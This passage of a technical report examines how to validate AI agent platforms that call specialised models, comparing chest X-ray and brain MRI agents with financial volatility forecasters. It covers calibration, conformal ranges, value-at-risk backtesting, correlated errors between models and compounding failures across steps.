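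R² penalises forecasts that are too large in magnitude, or too high by the same amount for every share. Neither error affects a portfolio that buys the top tenth of shares and sells the bottom tenth, because it depends only on how the forecasts rank the shares. For example, Rahimikia and colleagues tested Toto, a foundation model pretrained on measurements from computer systems, such as processor load. Given 512 days of history, it had an R² of −110.78%, so its squared errors were more than twice those from forecasting zero every time. The portfolio built on its rankings still had a Sharpe ratio of 6.10 before costs, close to CatBoost's 6.39.

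R² can also improve while the Sharpe ratio falls. When Rahimikia and colleagues increased the number of days TimesFM groups into one unit of input from 32 to 128, its R² improved by about 45 percentage points and its Sharpe ratio fell by 3.66. A developer who tuned the model on R² alone would have chosen 128 days, even though that setting made its ranking much worse.

On an agent platform, a forecast can be useful in one kind of tool call and misleading in another. If an orchestrator calls a model like Toto for a single share, it has nothing to rank the answer against, and it may tell a client to expect a rise of 4%. It also can't rank one model's forecasts alongside another's, because their scales may differ. The tool could prevent both mistakes by accepting only a full list of shares and returning each one's rank instead of a percentage.

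### A test of volatility forecasts

When a forecast sets the size of a position, its level matters as well as its order, and a forecast that is too low does the most harm. Brini scored models mainly with a measure called QLIKE, which penalises low forecasts more heavily:

QLIKE = V/F − ln(V/F) − 1,

where V is the realised variance and F is the forecast variance. If actual daily volatility is 1%, a forecast of 0.8% scores 0.116 and a forecast of 1.2% scores 0.059. The errors are equal in size, but the low forecast costs about twice as much.

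Brini compared nine foundation models, as released, with eight conventional models on 40 American stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. The table gives some of these models' losses relative to Log-HAR, averaged over the 50 assets. A model with a figure below 1 did better than Log-HAR.

| Model | 1 day ahead | 5 days ahead | 22 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Time Mixers | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
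| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| HAR | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |
| Chronos-Bolt, larger version | 1.065 | 1.088 | 1.180 |
| Toto | 1.169 | 1.241 | 1.132 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |

Only Tiny Time Mixers, the smallest model tested with under a million parameters, beat Log-HAR at all three horizons, and its lead was under 2%. For most assets, the model confidence set included both models. The lead at one and five days disappeared when Brini corrected all the models' forecasts, which were too low on average. Foundation models are much more competitive for volatility than for returns, but the choice of model matters far more than whether it is a foundation model. Toto, which ranked shares well, came eighth of the nine foundation models at one and five days.

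The result also depended on the error measure. On mean squared error, which treats high and low forecasts alike, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM 2.5 beat Log-HAR at every horizon. Beyond one day, they lost to it on QLIKE, which penalises low forecasts more heavily, because they tended to forecast too little volatility. A fund that chose one of them by squared error would on average hold larger positions than it intended.

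Brini also calculated what better forecasts are worth to an investor who sizes positions by much the same rule as the fund. Using one-day-ahead forecasts from Tiny Time Mixers instead of Log-HAR, the investor would have earned about 0.02% of wealth a year more before trading costs, or $2,000 on $10 million. After costs, the advantage rose to about 0.21%, mainly because the Tiny Time Mixers forecasts change less from day to day and so cause less trading. Even with a perfect forecast of the next day's variance, the investor would have earned less after costs than with Log-HAR, because following it every day would mean trading 73 times their wealth a year.

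Past accuracy was a poor guide to later accuracy for some models. HAR-J, a version of HAR with an extra term for sudden price jumps, was slightly better than Log-HAR at forecasting one day ahead before March 2020, with a loss of 0.199 against 0.205. From March 2020 it was clearly worse, at 0.231 against 0.192. A fund that chose HAR-J on its record up to the pandemic would have had one of the weaker models afterwards. Brini suggests averaging the forecasts of Tiny Time Mixers and Log-HAR, which make different errors. The average did about as well as the best single model, and a fund that used it would not have to choose one model for each asset.

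### Backtesting value at risk

A volatility forecast can also produce a loss limit, called the value at risk. The daily gains and losses on the fund's $10 million holding have a standard deviation of $100,000. If they follow a normal distribution with an average near zero, losses exceed 2.33 standard deviations on 1% of days, so the value at risk is about $233,000.

To backtest this limit, the fund counts the days on which the loss was larger. Each such day is an exceedance. If the true probability of an exceedance is p and days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceedances in 250 trading days, about a year, is

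P(k) = [250! / (k! (250 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ.

A correct model has p = 1% and produces an average of 2.5 exceedances a year, but by chance it produces five or more in about 11% of years. A model with a true rate of 2%, twice what it should be, still produces four or fewer in about 44% of years.

The Basel Committee, where banking supervisors agree on international standards, sorts these counts into green, yellow and red zones. A bank's capital requirement depends partly on a multiplier applied to its own risk figures. Under the committee's original 1996 rules, the multiplier was 3 in the green zone, rose with each exceedance in the yellow zone and was 4 in the red zone.

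| Exceedances in 250 days | Zone | Chance if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.02% | 3% |

A red-zone result is strong evidence against a model, because a correct model almost never reaches that zone. A yellow result is ambiguous, so supervisors look into the causes before drawing a conclusion. A green result is only weak evidence that a model is correct. If half of a bank's models were correct and the other half had a true rate of 2%, a third of the models in the green zone would be faulty.

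The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real fault. With one year of data and a cut-off of five exceedances, the power is only 56% against a true rate of 2%. A volatility forecast only 12% too low is enough to produce that rate, so the fault is easy to overlook. With four years of data and a cut-off of 15 exceedances in 1,000 days, the power rises to about 90%, and a correct model fails about 8% of the time. But over four years the market may change, and the bank may well replace the model. Testing many portfolios at once helps less than it seems to, because a crash pushes most of them past their limits on the same day.

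A simple count also ignores when exceedances happen and how large they are. A model with four exceedances stays in the green zone whether they fall in one week of a crash or are spread over a year, though the cluster suggests that the model reacts too slowly. A loss of $234,000 counts the same as a loss of $2 million. Supervisors therefore look at more than the zones, and a US bank would also consult the model risk guidance in SR 26-2.

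Large errors show up much faster. When the orchestrator treated a daily volatility as an annual one, it bought nearly $160 million of shares with an estimated value at risk of only $233,000. The holding would lose more than that on about 44% of days, so a backtest would reveal the problem within a week or two, but only if the fund tested the limit the orchestrator used as well as the forecasting model's output.

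### How imaging and finance compare

| | Medical imaging | Financial forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Biopsy, follow-up or an expert panel; often costly and sometimes disputed | Published prices for returns; an estimate from five-minute returns for volatility; a count of exceedances for a loss limit |
| Delay before outcomes are known | Hours for a CT scan that confirms a pneumothorax; up to two years for a missed breast cancer | One day for a daily forecast; several years to judge a 1% loss limit |
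| Stability of the data | Anatomy hardly changes, but scanners, patients and reporting habits do | Markets can change within days, and trades based on forecasts can move prices |
| Cost of error | Falls on individual patients; a missed case may be irreversible | Grows with the size of the position; many holdings can lose money on the same day |

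## Confidence scores and disagreement between models

An orchestrator often has to judge how far to rely on a model's output, or which of two conflicting outputs to use. Many models return a number that could help, such as a probability of pneumonia or a 90% range for tomorrow's return. That number is only useful if somebody has checked the model's earlier numbers against the actual outcomes.

### Calibration and accuracy

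A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Formally,

P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p for every score p that the model gives,

where Y is 1 for patients with the condition and 0 for everyone else. Out of 100 patients with a score of 0.62 for pneumonia, about 62 should have pneumonia.

A calibrated model can still be useless. If 1% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, a model that returns 0.01 for every X-ray is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which patients have it. A model can also be accurate but badly calibrated. Suppose it returns 0.40 for every patient with pneumonia and 0.30 for every patient without it. A threshold of 0.35 classifies every patient correctly, but the calibrated probabilities would be 1 and 0.

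The Brier score is a common measure for classifiers. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better. A confidence score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the patient has the condition and 0.81 if not, which heavily penalises overconfidence. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to distinguish patients who have the condition from those who don't, and it can make a poor model look good when the condition is rare. If 1% of patients have the condition, a model that always returns 0.01 has a Brier score of 0.0099, so a hospital should compare other models with that figure rather than with zero. To check calibration alone, testers can collect all the films with scores in a narrow range, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and count how many of those patients had pneumonia.

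The simplest measure of a forecast range is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside it. A 90% range for the next day's return should contain the actual return on about 90% of days. Counting exceedances in a value-at-risk backtest tests the coverage of a range that has only a lower end. Testers also need to report the width of the ranges, because a model could reach 90% coverage with a range too wide to be useful on nine days out of ten and one too narrow to contain the return on the tenth.

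### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of almost any model into a range with guaranteed coverage. Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, describe the usual version, which sets aside some past cases that the model did not train on. Suppose there are 99 of them. The method calculates the size of the model's error in each case, sorts the errors and takes the 90th smallest. It then adds that amount to the next forecast and subtracts it to get a 90% range. With n past cases and an allowed miss rate α, it takes the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the guarantee is

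P(outcome falls in the range) ≥ 1 − α.

If the new case is the same kind of case as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even for a poor model, but its range will be wide.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. Patients who arrive at one hospital over one year roughly meet this assumption. An orchestrator that chooses which patients' films to send can break it, because the new films then differ in kind from the old ones. The guarantee also applies only to average coverage across all cases. If a tenth of the films come from portable machines, coverage could be 50% on those films and 94% on the rest, and the average would still be about 90%.

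Financial returns aren't exchangeable, since turbulent days cluster, but clustering alone may reduce coverage less than one would expect. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, simulated series in which each value depends on the previous few. They found that the loss of coverage grew with the length of that dependence and shrank as they added past cases. They then proved a similar limit on the loss for a broad class of series whose general behaviour stays the same over time. Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, compared several methods on monthly sales, and a version of the ordinary conformal method reached its 90% coverage target with the best efficiency.

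Market behaviour changes over time, which is the bigger problem. *Conformal Kelly* (2026) tested ranges meant to cover 75% of outcomes for eight assets. Over the whole test period they covered 74.5%, close to the target. But they covered too little in 2022, when share volatility nearly doubled, and too much in 2023–24, when it fell back. The paper labels this split as post hoc, so it illustrates the problem but is weaker evidence of its size. A fund that looked only at the overall figure would not have known that its ranges were too narrow when volatility was high.

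One remedy, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the range after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed. With a target α of 10% and γ of 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so over a long period about 10% of outcomes fall outside the range whatever the market does. The catch, as *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (2026) points out, is that this method adapts only after the misses have happened. The paper instead gives more weight to past days when the market was in a similar state to today's. That can widen the range before the first large loss, but it gives up the long-run guarantee.

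Total coverage can also hide where the misses fall. In one of Cuonzo and Deliu's simulations, where large losses were more common than large gains, a standard 90% range covered 90.5% of outcomes. The other 9.5% all fell below the range, when an even split would have put about 5% there. A fund that used the lower end as its loss limit would exceed that limit almost twice as often as planned. Setting each end separately cut the share of outcomes below the range to 4.8% and made the range about 15% wider.

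### From 0.62 to "likely pneumonia"

Suppose a classifier returns 0.62 for pneumonia and the orchestrator writes "likely pneumonia" in its summary. A doctor reading the summary can't tell whether the score was 0.55 or 0.95. The summary also omits the developers' threshold for a positive result. If that threshold was 0.70, the classifier's result was negative, and the summary reports the opposite.

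The most serious loss is information about the population on which the developers calibrated the model. Suppose they used emergency patients, 20% of whom had pneumonia. The odds of pneumonia before the X-ray were 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and a score of 0.62 means odds of 0.62/0.38 = 1.63, so the X-ray multiplied the odds by about 6.5. If the orchestrator now sends routine X-rays from a group in which 1% have pneumonia, the same evidence raises the odds from about 0.010 to 0.066, which is a probability of 6%. This assumes that X-rays of patients with pneumonia look much the same in both groups, and that X-rays of patients without it do too. A report of "likely pneumonia" would then be wrong, even though the classifier is working as it did in its test.

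A better reply would include what the orchestrator needs to interpret the score, and would have a way to refuse:

```json
{"finding": "pneumonia", "status": "ok",
 "probability": 0.62, "threshold": 0.70, "above_threshold": false,
 "calibrated_on": "emergency patients aged 18-95, 20% with pneumonia",
 "model_version": "3.1"}

{"finding": "pneumonia", "status": "refused",
 "probability": null, "reason": "patient aged 4, tested range 18-95"}
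```

The orchestrator could still ignore these fields, so it is safer to have code copy the probability and threshold into the summary and have the language model write only the text around them.

*X-Ragent* describes an agent that refuses to release measurements, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest, if they aren't valid for the type of X-ray. Separate code checks the view and makes this decision. The language model can choose to enlarge part of the image or look up a condition, but it has no control over the measurements. The agent answered 71.7% of the questions in ChestAgentBench correctly, compared with 63.1% for MedRAX. Extra training and other tools also contributed to that gain, so it doesn't show how much the refusals helped.

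Orchestrators also state how confident they are, but these statements are weak evidence that an answer is right. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) observes that most methods for calibrating language models deal with single, self-contained answers, whereas an agent's answer depends on a chain of calls. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that signals from inside the language model predicted success far more reliably than the text it generated. A hospital that rents a commercial model usually can't see those signals, but it can record the answers the agent marks "high confidence" and count how many were right.

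### When two models agree

Checking a result against a second model adds less confidence if both models make the same mistakes.

Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and two classifiers each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The prior odds of pneumonia are 1 to 9, and a positive result from one classifier multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which gives even odds, or a 50% probability. If the classifiers' errors are independent, a second positive result multiplies the odds by 9 again, which gives 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second classifier only repeats the first, the probability stays at 50%.

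| Per 10,000 patients | Both flag, pneumonia | Both flag, no pneumonia | Share of double flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| Second model repeats the first for half of patients | 855 | 495 | 63% |
| Second model always repeats the first | 900 | 900 | 50% |

The middle row assumes that the second model's errors are independent for the other half of the patients. Even then, most of the benefit disappears.

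Independence here means that, among patients with the same true condition, one model is equally likely to be wrong whether the other is right or wrong. Two good classifiers will agree on most patients because both detect pneumonia, even if their errors are independent. Shared errors are a real risk with chest X-ray models, because many developers train on the same few public collections, with labels that software extracted from the same reports. An orchestrator that sends both models the same badly prepared image adds another shared cause of error.

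A hospital can measure how much the classifiers' errors overlap by testing them on films it has already labelled. Among patients without pneumonia, the two classifiers in the example would both raise a false alarm for 1% if their errors were independent and for 10% if one copied the other. An orchestrator cannot determine the overlap from two positive replies alone.

When the two models disagree, the positive result multiplies the odds by 9 and the negative one divides them by 9. If the models' errors are independent, the two effects cancel and the patient's probability returns to the original 10%. Choosing one answer over the other makes sense only if there is reason to think one model is better for this film.

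### How agents settle conflicts

*Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, a paper from February 2026, describes an agent that uses two medical models, MedGemma and Lingshu, to answer questions about X-rays. When the models disagree during training, the agent tries accepting one answer and gets a reward if its final answer is right. Over many questions, it learns which model does better on which kind of question.

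On 618 questions from CheXbench, a chest X-ray benchmark, the trained agent was right 73.8% of the time. Lingshu alone scored 70.2% and MedGemma 66.7%. MedRAX's method, with the same language model and tools but no training in settling conflicts between the tools, scored 69.6%, slightly below Lingshu, its best tool.

The results on the conflicts themselves are more modest. When the tools disagreed and one of them was right, the trained agent picked the right one 63.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for MedRAX's method and 50% for choosing at random. The published percentages imply about 174 such conflicts, so the agent's lead over MedRAX's method is about 11 questions. The results also varied by question type. The agent chose correctly 89.7% of the time on one set of questions, but 56.3% of the time on the largest set, where MedRAX's method scored 55.5%.

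*CXRAgent* (Lou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checks each claim against the image instead of learning a record for each tool. A validator lists what in the X-ray supports the claim and what contradicts it, then gives a verdict in words, such as "not well-supported". The agent may then set up a team of simulated specialists before it answers. The best version scored 67.0% on a broader selection of CheXbench tasks, compared with 60.3% for its language model alone and 56.7% for MedRAX with the same language model. The 67.0% can't be compared with the 73.8% above because the tasks differ.

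Lou and colleagues also added the parts one at a time. Tools raised the overall score from 60.3% to 63.0%, the validator raised it to 65.4%, and the team raised it to 67.0%. But on one task, identifying which view an X-ray shows, tools without the validator lowered accuracy from 86.6% for the language model alone to 83.6%. Adding the validator restored it to 86.6%. When GPT-4o ran the agent, tools lowered accuracy on this task from 79.0% to 72.7%, and the validator recovered only 0.6 percentage points. A validator that reads the same image as the model it checks can miss the same things.

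When its tools disagree, *RadAgents* (2026) retrieves the three most similar X-rays and their reports from a large collection, and a language model called the synthesizer uses them to resolve the conflict. The system answered 73.6% of ChestAgentBench questions correctly with retrieval and 66.9% without it. In a smaller test, 62% of the retrieved cases improved the answer and 14% made it worse. Retrieving five cases instead of three raised the first share only to 65% but the second to 20%.

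In the same test, the tools disagreed in 38 of 100 cases. The synthesizer resolved 26.3% of these conflicts with a 4-billion-parameter language model, 44.7% with the default 8-billion-parameter model, and 60.5% with a 30-billion-parameter one. A larger model helps, and current commercial models may do better still, but 38 cases are too few to say by how much. In a worked example, RadAgents overrules a measurement of the windpipe's position because another model and two of the three retrieved cases contradict it. It labels the result "Confidence: High", but the example doesn't show how often such labels are right.

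### The trust rule as another model

A learned rule for choosing between tools is one more model to validate, because it takes inputs, returns an answer and has been fitted to data. Validating the tools separately doesn't validate the rule.

*Mind the Tool Failures* gives good evidence for the objection. It compared ways of combining six chest X-ray tools. It developed the learned rules on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and also tested them on other collections, including RSNA, a set of X-rays for detecting pneumonia. The table shows accuracy.

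| Rule | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | RSNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the best tool for each finding | 80.1% | 80.4% | 49.2% |
| Weight the tools by logistic regression | 78.4% | 79.1% | 45.9% |
| Majority vote, with ties counted as negative | 76.6% | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| Agent trained by reinforcement learning | 85.9% | 81.0% | 77.2% |

Picking the best tool for each finding worked well on familiar data but scored only 49.2% on RSNA, probably because the rule chose CheXagent for pneumonia. CheXagent was the most accurate of the six tools on both familiar collections, but it also scored 49.2% on RSNA, while the other five scored between 68% and 72%. A simple vote, which didn't use the tools' past results, did far better on RSNA because it didn't depend on a single tool.

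The trained agent shows that a learned rule can carry over to new data. Its reward was based on the Brier score, with a bonus for correctly overruling the majority. It beat the vote on RSNA by 2.7 percentage points, and the four rules ranked in the same order by F1 score. Only testing all the learned rules on outside data could show which would carry over.

An orchestrator without a learned trust rule still has to choose between conflicting answers, so leaving the rule out doesn't avoid the problem. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* gives an example in which an untrained agent accepted Lingshu's wrong answer over MedGemma's correct one, probably because Lingshu gave a longer explanation. If so, the agent was in effect using length as its trust rule, which is worse than the rule most developers would write.

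A hospital can avoid an endless series of checks by testing the combined answer against a reference standard, which tests the tools and the rule for combining them together. It should report results separately for cases where the tools disagree, because these are usually a minority and a good average can hide poor choices among them. This takes a lot of data. If two tools disagree on 5% of films, a hospital needs 4,000 labelled films to get 200 conflicts. A hospital with fewer labelled films would do better to use a fixed vote or send conflicts to a radiologist.

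### Two volatility forecasts that agree

Suppose the fund's orchestrator calls two volatility forecasters, and both return 1% a day. The orchestrator may well report that two models confirm the figure. If both were trained on overlapping price histories, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

Let each forecast have a typical error of s, with a correlation of ρ between the two models' errors. The typical error of their average is then

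s × √[(1 + ρ)/2].

If two volatility forecasts each have a typical error of 20% of the true volatility, and their errors are independent, averaging them cuts the error to about 14%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging cuts it only to 19.5%, so the second forecast barely improves accuracy.

The formula also assumes that neither model consistently forecasts too high or too low. Two models trained mostly on calm years may both forecast too low, as the models in Brini's test did on average. If both are 12% too low, their average will be too, which is enough to double the exceedances of a 1% loss limit. Shared input data can also cause the same error in both models. For example, if the data isn't adjusted for a share split, both forecasts will be too high.

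A fund could instead let the orchestrator rely on whichever forecaster has the better record. This trust rule can fail when the market changes, just as the rule that favoured CheXagent failed on new X-rays. For example, HAR-J's record before March 2020 would have misled the fund. Averaging the two forecasts is safer if the models make different errors.

The fund should therefore calculate the correlation between the two models' past errors before it treats their agreement as evidence. It should calculate this separately for turbulent periods, when a shared mistake costs the most. Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. If two models whose forecasts are normally close suddenly predict 1% and 2%, one of them may have received an incomplete or outdated price history, and code can check for that before anyone uses either forecast.

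## Whether validated models make a validated system

Suppose a hospital has thoroughly tested its pneumothorax classifier, and a fund has done the same with its volatility forecaster. Each then connects its model to an agent platform. The platform's supplier might argue that the platform itself needs little testing, because every model in it has already passed. Written out in full, the argument is:

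1. Each specialised model is valid for its intended use.
2. The orchestrator calls the right model for each task.
3. It gives the model the right input.
4. It reads the reply faithfully.
5. Errors in one step do not compound in later steps.
6. Therefore, the system is valid for its use.

Tests of the models support only the first line. Of the next four claims, three are about the orchestrator and one is about how the steps combine. Four studies of imaging agents, published in 2026, give evidence on all four claims.

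### The arithmetic of several steps

Suppose a job has four necessary steps, and each succeeds 95% of the time. If the steps fail independently, all four succeed in 0.95⁴ = 81% of runs. If they don't fail independently, the figure can be anywhere from 80% to 95%. At worst, the failures all fall on different runs and spoil 20% of them. At best, they all fall on the same 5%. For steps with success rates p₁ … pₙ,

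1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

To succeed 95% of the time overall, a job with four independent steps needs each of them to succeed about 98.7% of the time.

When two models check each other, shared causes of failure are harmful because the second model repeats the first one's mistakes. In a chain of four steps that must all succeed, shared causes do less harm than separate ones. For example, a blurred film that makes all four steps fail ruins one run, while four unrelated faults can ruin four runs.

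An agent's average score across the steps of a job can hide how rarely it completes the whole job. *FEDAGENTBENCH* (Saha, Strong and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that set up federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' data. One test, on tissue images, had seven steps with five attempts at each. With explicit instructions, GPT-4o succeeded in 23 of the 35 attempts, an average of 66%. But it failed all five attempts at one step, checking whether a hospital's data suited the task, so it could not have completed a job that needed all seven. GPT-4.1 averaged 94%, failing once at each of two steps. If its attempts formed five complete runs, only three or four would have succeeded at every step. Both models are old now, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones.

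Multiplying the steps' scores also assumes that each score, such as the classifier's, still holds for the films that the earlier steps send.

### Failures that stop the run and failures that don't

In the example with four independent steps, about 19% of runs contain a fault. If every fault stops the run with an error message, the system finishes 81% of jobs, all without faults. If no fault stops the run, a system with equally reliable steps finishes every job, but 19% of its results rest on a faulty step, and nobody can tell which ones without rechecking them all.

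Unlike a visible failure, a silent one also gives people no chance to act before the next step uses the wrong result, which is how a misread volatility led to a $160 million holding.

Stopping also has drawbacks. A system that stops on a fifth of films saves no time on those films, and a forecaster that fails on the most turbulent days leaves the fund holding yesterday's position when risk is highest. Still, detecting faults can prevent many failures. Suppose code catches 80% of each step's faults and reruns the step, with the rerun succeeding 95% of the time. Each step's success rate rises from 95% to 98.8%, and the whole job's from 81% to 95%. These gains depend on the rerun being able to give a different result, which it can't if the same model runs on the same wrong film.

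### Whether the orchestrator picks the right model

*Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis* (Erdur, Scholz and colleagues, April 2026) tested agents that measure brain tumours on MRI. The agents had 24 tools, including separate models for outlining different kinds of tumour. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each ran the tools in three arrangements. In the first, one agent had every tool. In the second, specialist agents handed the whole conversation to one another. In the third, the specialists called one another as tools, using short structured requests.

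The study compared each run's tool calls with a reference plan. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that were in the plan, and recall is the share of the plan's calls that the agent made. The table gives Gemini's results on 75 cases that involved comparing scans from different dates.

| Arrangement | Precision | Recall | Preparation errors | Outlining errors | Values right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
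| One agent | 98.8% | 99.6% | 2 | 0 | 92.4% |
| Handing over the conversation | 95.3% | 98.3% | 8 | 0 | 91.4% |
| Calling one another as tools | 81.4% | 96.9% | 34 | 21 | 81.2% |

With the same language model and the same tools, the agents made no outlining errors in two arrangements and 21 in the third. Most of the 21 came from choosing the wrong outlining model, particularly for patients who had already had surgery. The agents in the third arrangement also repeated preparation steps, such as removing the skull from an image that no longer had one. Repeating that step altered the image and made the outline worse. These problems barely show in the recall of 96.9%, because the agents made nearly all the planned calls and then added harmful ones.

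Whether an orchestrator picks the right model therefore depends on both how developers connect the agents and which language model they use. GPT-5.4 made far fewer of these errors, with five outlining errors in the third arrangement and none in the other two. A supplier that changes the arrangement can't rely on tool-choice results from the old one.

Erdur and colleagues also found that an agent can call the right tools and still give a wrong answer. GPT-5.4, in the arrangement where specialists hand over the conversation, matched the reference plan perfectly in 64 runs, but in 17 of them (27%) at least one value in the final answer was wrong. The paper attributes such errors to the limits of the tools, which casts doubt on the first premise. The tools were well-regarded models, and several had won a public competition on brain tumours, but that doesn't make them accurate enough for every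 measurement a doctor might request. Some of the 17 failures may have had another cause, because the comparison with the reference plan ignored the order of the calls.

### Whether it passes the right input

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MEDVISTAGYM*, give the most detailed breakdown of what goes wrong around a tool call. They built a training environment with 15 tools for medical images and text, including programs that enlarge part of an image, outline an organ or look up a drug. They then sorted failed cases from GPT-5 and InternVL3-8B, a small open model, by type of error. The table shows the share of failed cases with each error, and a case can have more than one.

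| Error | GPT-5 | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | 2.8% | 11.7% |
| Wrong name for an argument | 0% | 16.1% |
| Argument in the wrong format | 19.2% | 21.0% |
| Argument with the wrong content | 22.1% | 56.7% |
| Malformed or misread tool output | 31.9% | 15.5% |
| Wrong reasoning after the call | 11.6% | 73.8% |

A schema can catch the errors in the first three rows before the tool runs, but not an argument with the wrong content, such as a box drawn around the wrong organ. The box is well formed, so it passes the schema, and the tool will process whatever is inside it. For both models, wrong content was more common than any one of the other three errors.

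These figures are shares of failures, so they don't measure how likely any one call is to go wrong. GPT-5 is well behind current models. Comparing the two models suggests that stronger models reason better after a call, but wrong content still appeared in over a fifth of GPT-5's failures.

### Whether it reads the reply faithfully

In one MedVistaGym case, an agent misidentified a wrist fracture even though all three of its tools had worked, so testing the tools alone would not have revealed the error. The agent had to name the type of fracture in an X-ray. It outlined the area, sharpened the image and correctly located the break at the wrist end of the radius, a bone in the forearm. It then called the break a Jones fracture, which occurs in a bone of the foot, instead of a Smith fracture.

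Lu and colleagues also trained InternVL3-8B to use the tools. Training raised its rate of calling a suitable tool in the correct format from 24.2% to 99.0%. Accuracy on medical questions rose much less, from 54.7% without tools to 63.1% with tools and training, so more than a third of the answers were still wrong.

A harder test covers whole examinations instead of selected images. *MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* (2026), first released in March, introduces software that lets an agent operate the programs radiologists and pathologists use, and a benchmark for such agents. The agent searches a complete scan, answers a question and reports evidence for its answer, such as the coordinates of a tumour. Code checks the evidence against an expert's outline that the agent can't see.

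In one case, the agent had to judge whether a brain tumour had responded to treatment. It drew the same box at the same place on the screen for scans from two dates, converted the boxes to millimetres and reported tumour diameters from them. Its figures showed the tumour growing by 119%, when it had actually shrunk. The conversion tool correctly turned positions on the screen into positions in the body, but the agent treated the result as a measurement of the tumour, although nothing had measured the tumour's edges.

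### Whether errors compound

Scores in *MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* fall steeply when an answer counts only if its evidence is also correct. The table shows these scores for two of the stronger models.

| Task | GPT-5.5, answer only | GPT-5.5, answer and evidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer only | Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of brain tumour (MRI) | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
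| Response to treatment (MRI) | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Lung cancer (PET and CT) | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The evidence mostly supports the answers for large brain tumours, which are easy to find, but it rarely does on the other two tasks. The treatment question has four options, so a score of 0.33 is only a little better than guessing. The combined score may be too harsh on some runs, because an agent could see a tumour but report its coordinates inaccurately. But a radiologist needs those coordinates to check an answer, and would look at healthy tissue if they were wrong.

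One lung case shows how a later step can strengthen an earlier mistake. A specialised model outlined a tumour and placed its centre within 2 millimetres of the correct position. The agent discarded this outline, picked its own point about 21 centimetres away and had the same model outline whatever was there. It then used the new outline as evidence and reported a tumour in the lower right lung with no spread to the lymph nodes. The tumour was actually in the upper left lung and had spread to the lymph nodes.

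Repeated runs of the same case can also differ. On a case that involved aligning two brain scans, one agent completed the expected sequence in 3 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 7% to 65%. Repeated attempts to outline a tumour on another case ranged from a plausible outline to one that covered healthy brain, and two runs produced no outline. The alignment and outlining software was the same each time, so the variation came from how the agent used it.

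In *NeuroAgent*, Zhong, Xia and colleagues (2026) scored three stages of a brain imaging pipeline separately. The agent first works out what a researcher wants, then writes code to prepare the scans, then combines the results into one table. With Qwen3.5-27B, the best language model tested, the agent passed 100% of 18 cases at the first stage, 84.8% of 33 at the second and 50% of 8 at the third. If those rates held for a single set of jobs, 35% to 50% of the jobs would pass all three stages. Eight cases are far too few to estimate the last rate precisely, but the pipeline is clearly much less reliable than its first stage.

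When a script crashes, NeuroAgent reads the error message and rewrites the code. When a script finishes, a validator checks that the expected files exist and have the right structure. It doesn't check the alignment of the brain, so a well-labelled file with a badly aligned brain would pass. Zhong and colleagues used the prepared data to train classifiers that separated people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, with an AUC of 0.95. This suggests the agent preserved much of the useful information. However, the classifiers also used clinical data, and the study didn't compare the results with those from scans prepared by an ordinary script.

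The number of steps in a task doesn't always explain how much accuracy falls. In the study by Erdur and colleagues, reference plans averaged 7.6 actions for a single scan and 13.1 for a comparison over time when specialists handed over the conversation. If accuracy fell by the same fraction with every action, GPT-5.4's score of 95.6% on single scans would become 92.6% on comparisons, close to the actual 92.5%. Claude's 98.4% would become 97.3%, but it actually fell to 90.7%, so the comparisons were harder in ways that the number of actions doesn't capture.

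Agents also sometimes correct their tools' errors. In another MedVistaGym case, two tools failed to find the structures in a microscope image. The trained agent rejected their output because it didn't fit the question, and answered correctly from the image instead. An orchestrator can therefore make a system better than its tools. A supplier that relies on this ability has to show how often the orchestrator corrects errors and how often it discards good results.

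### A gap that remains even if the premises are true

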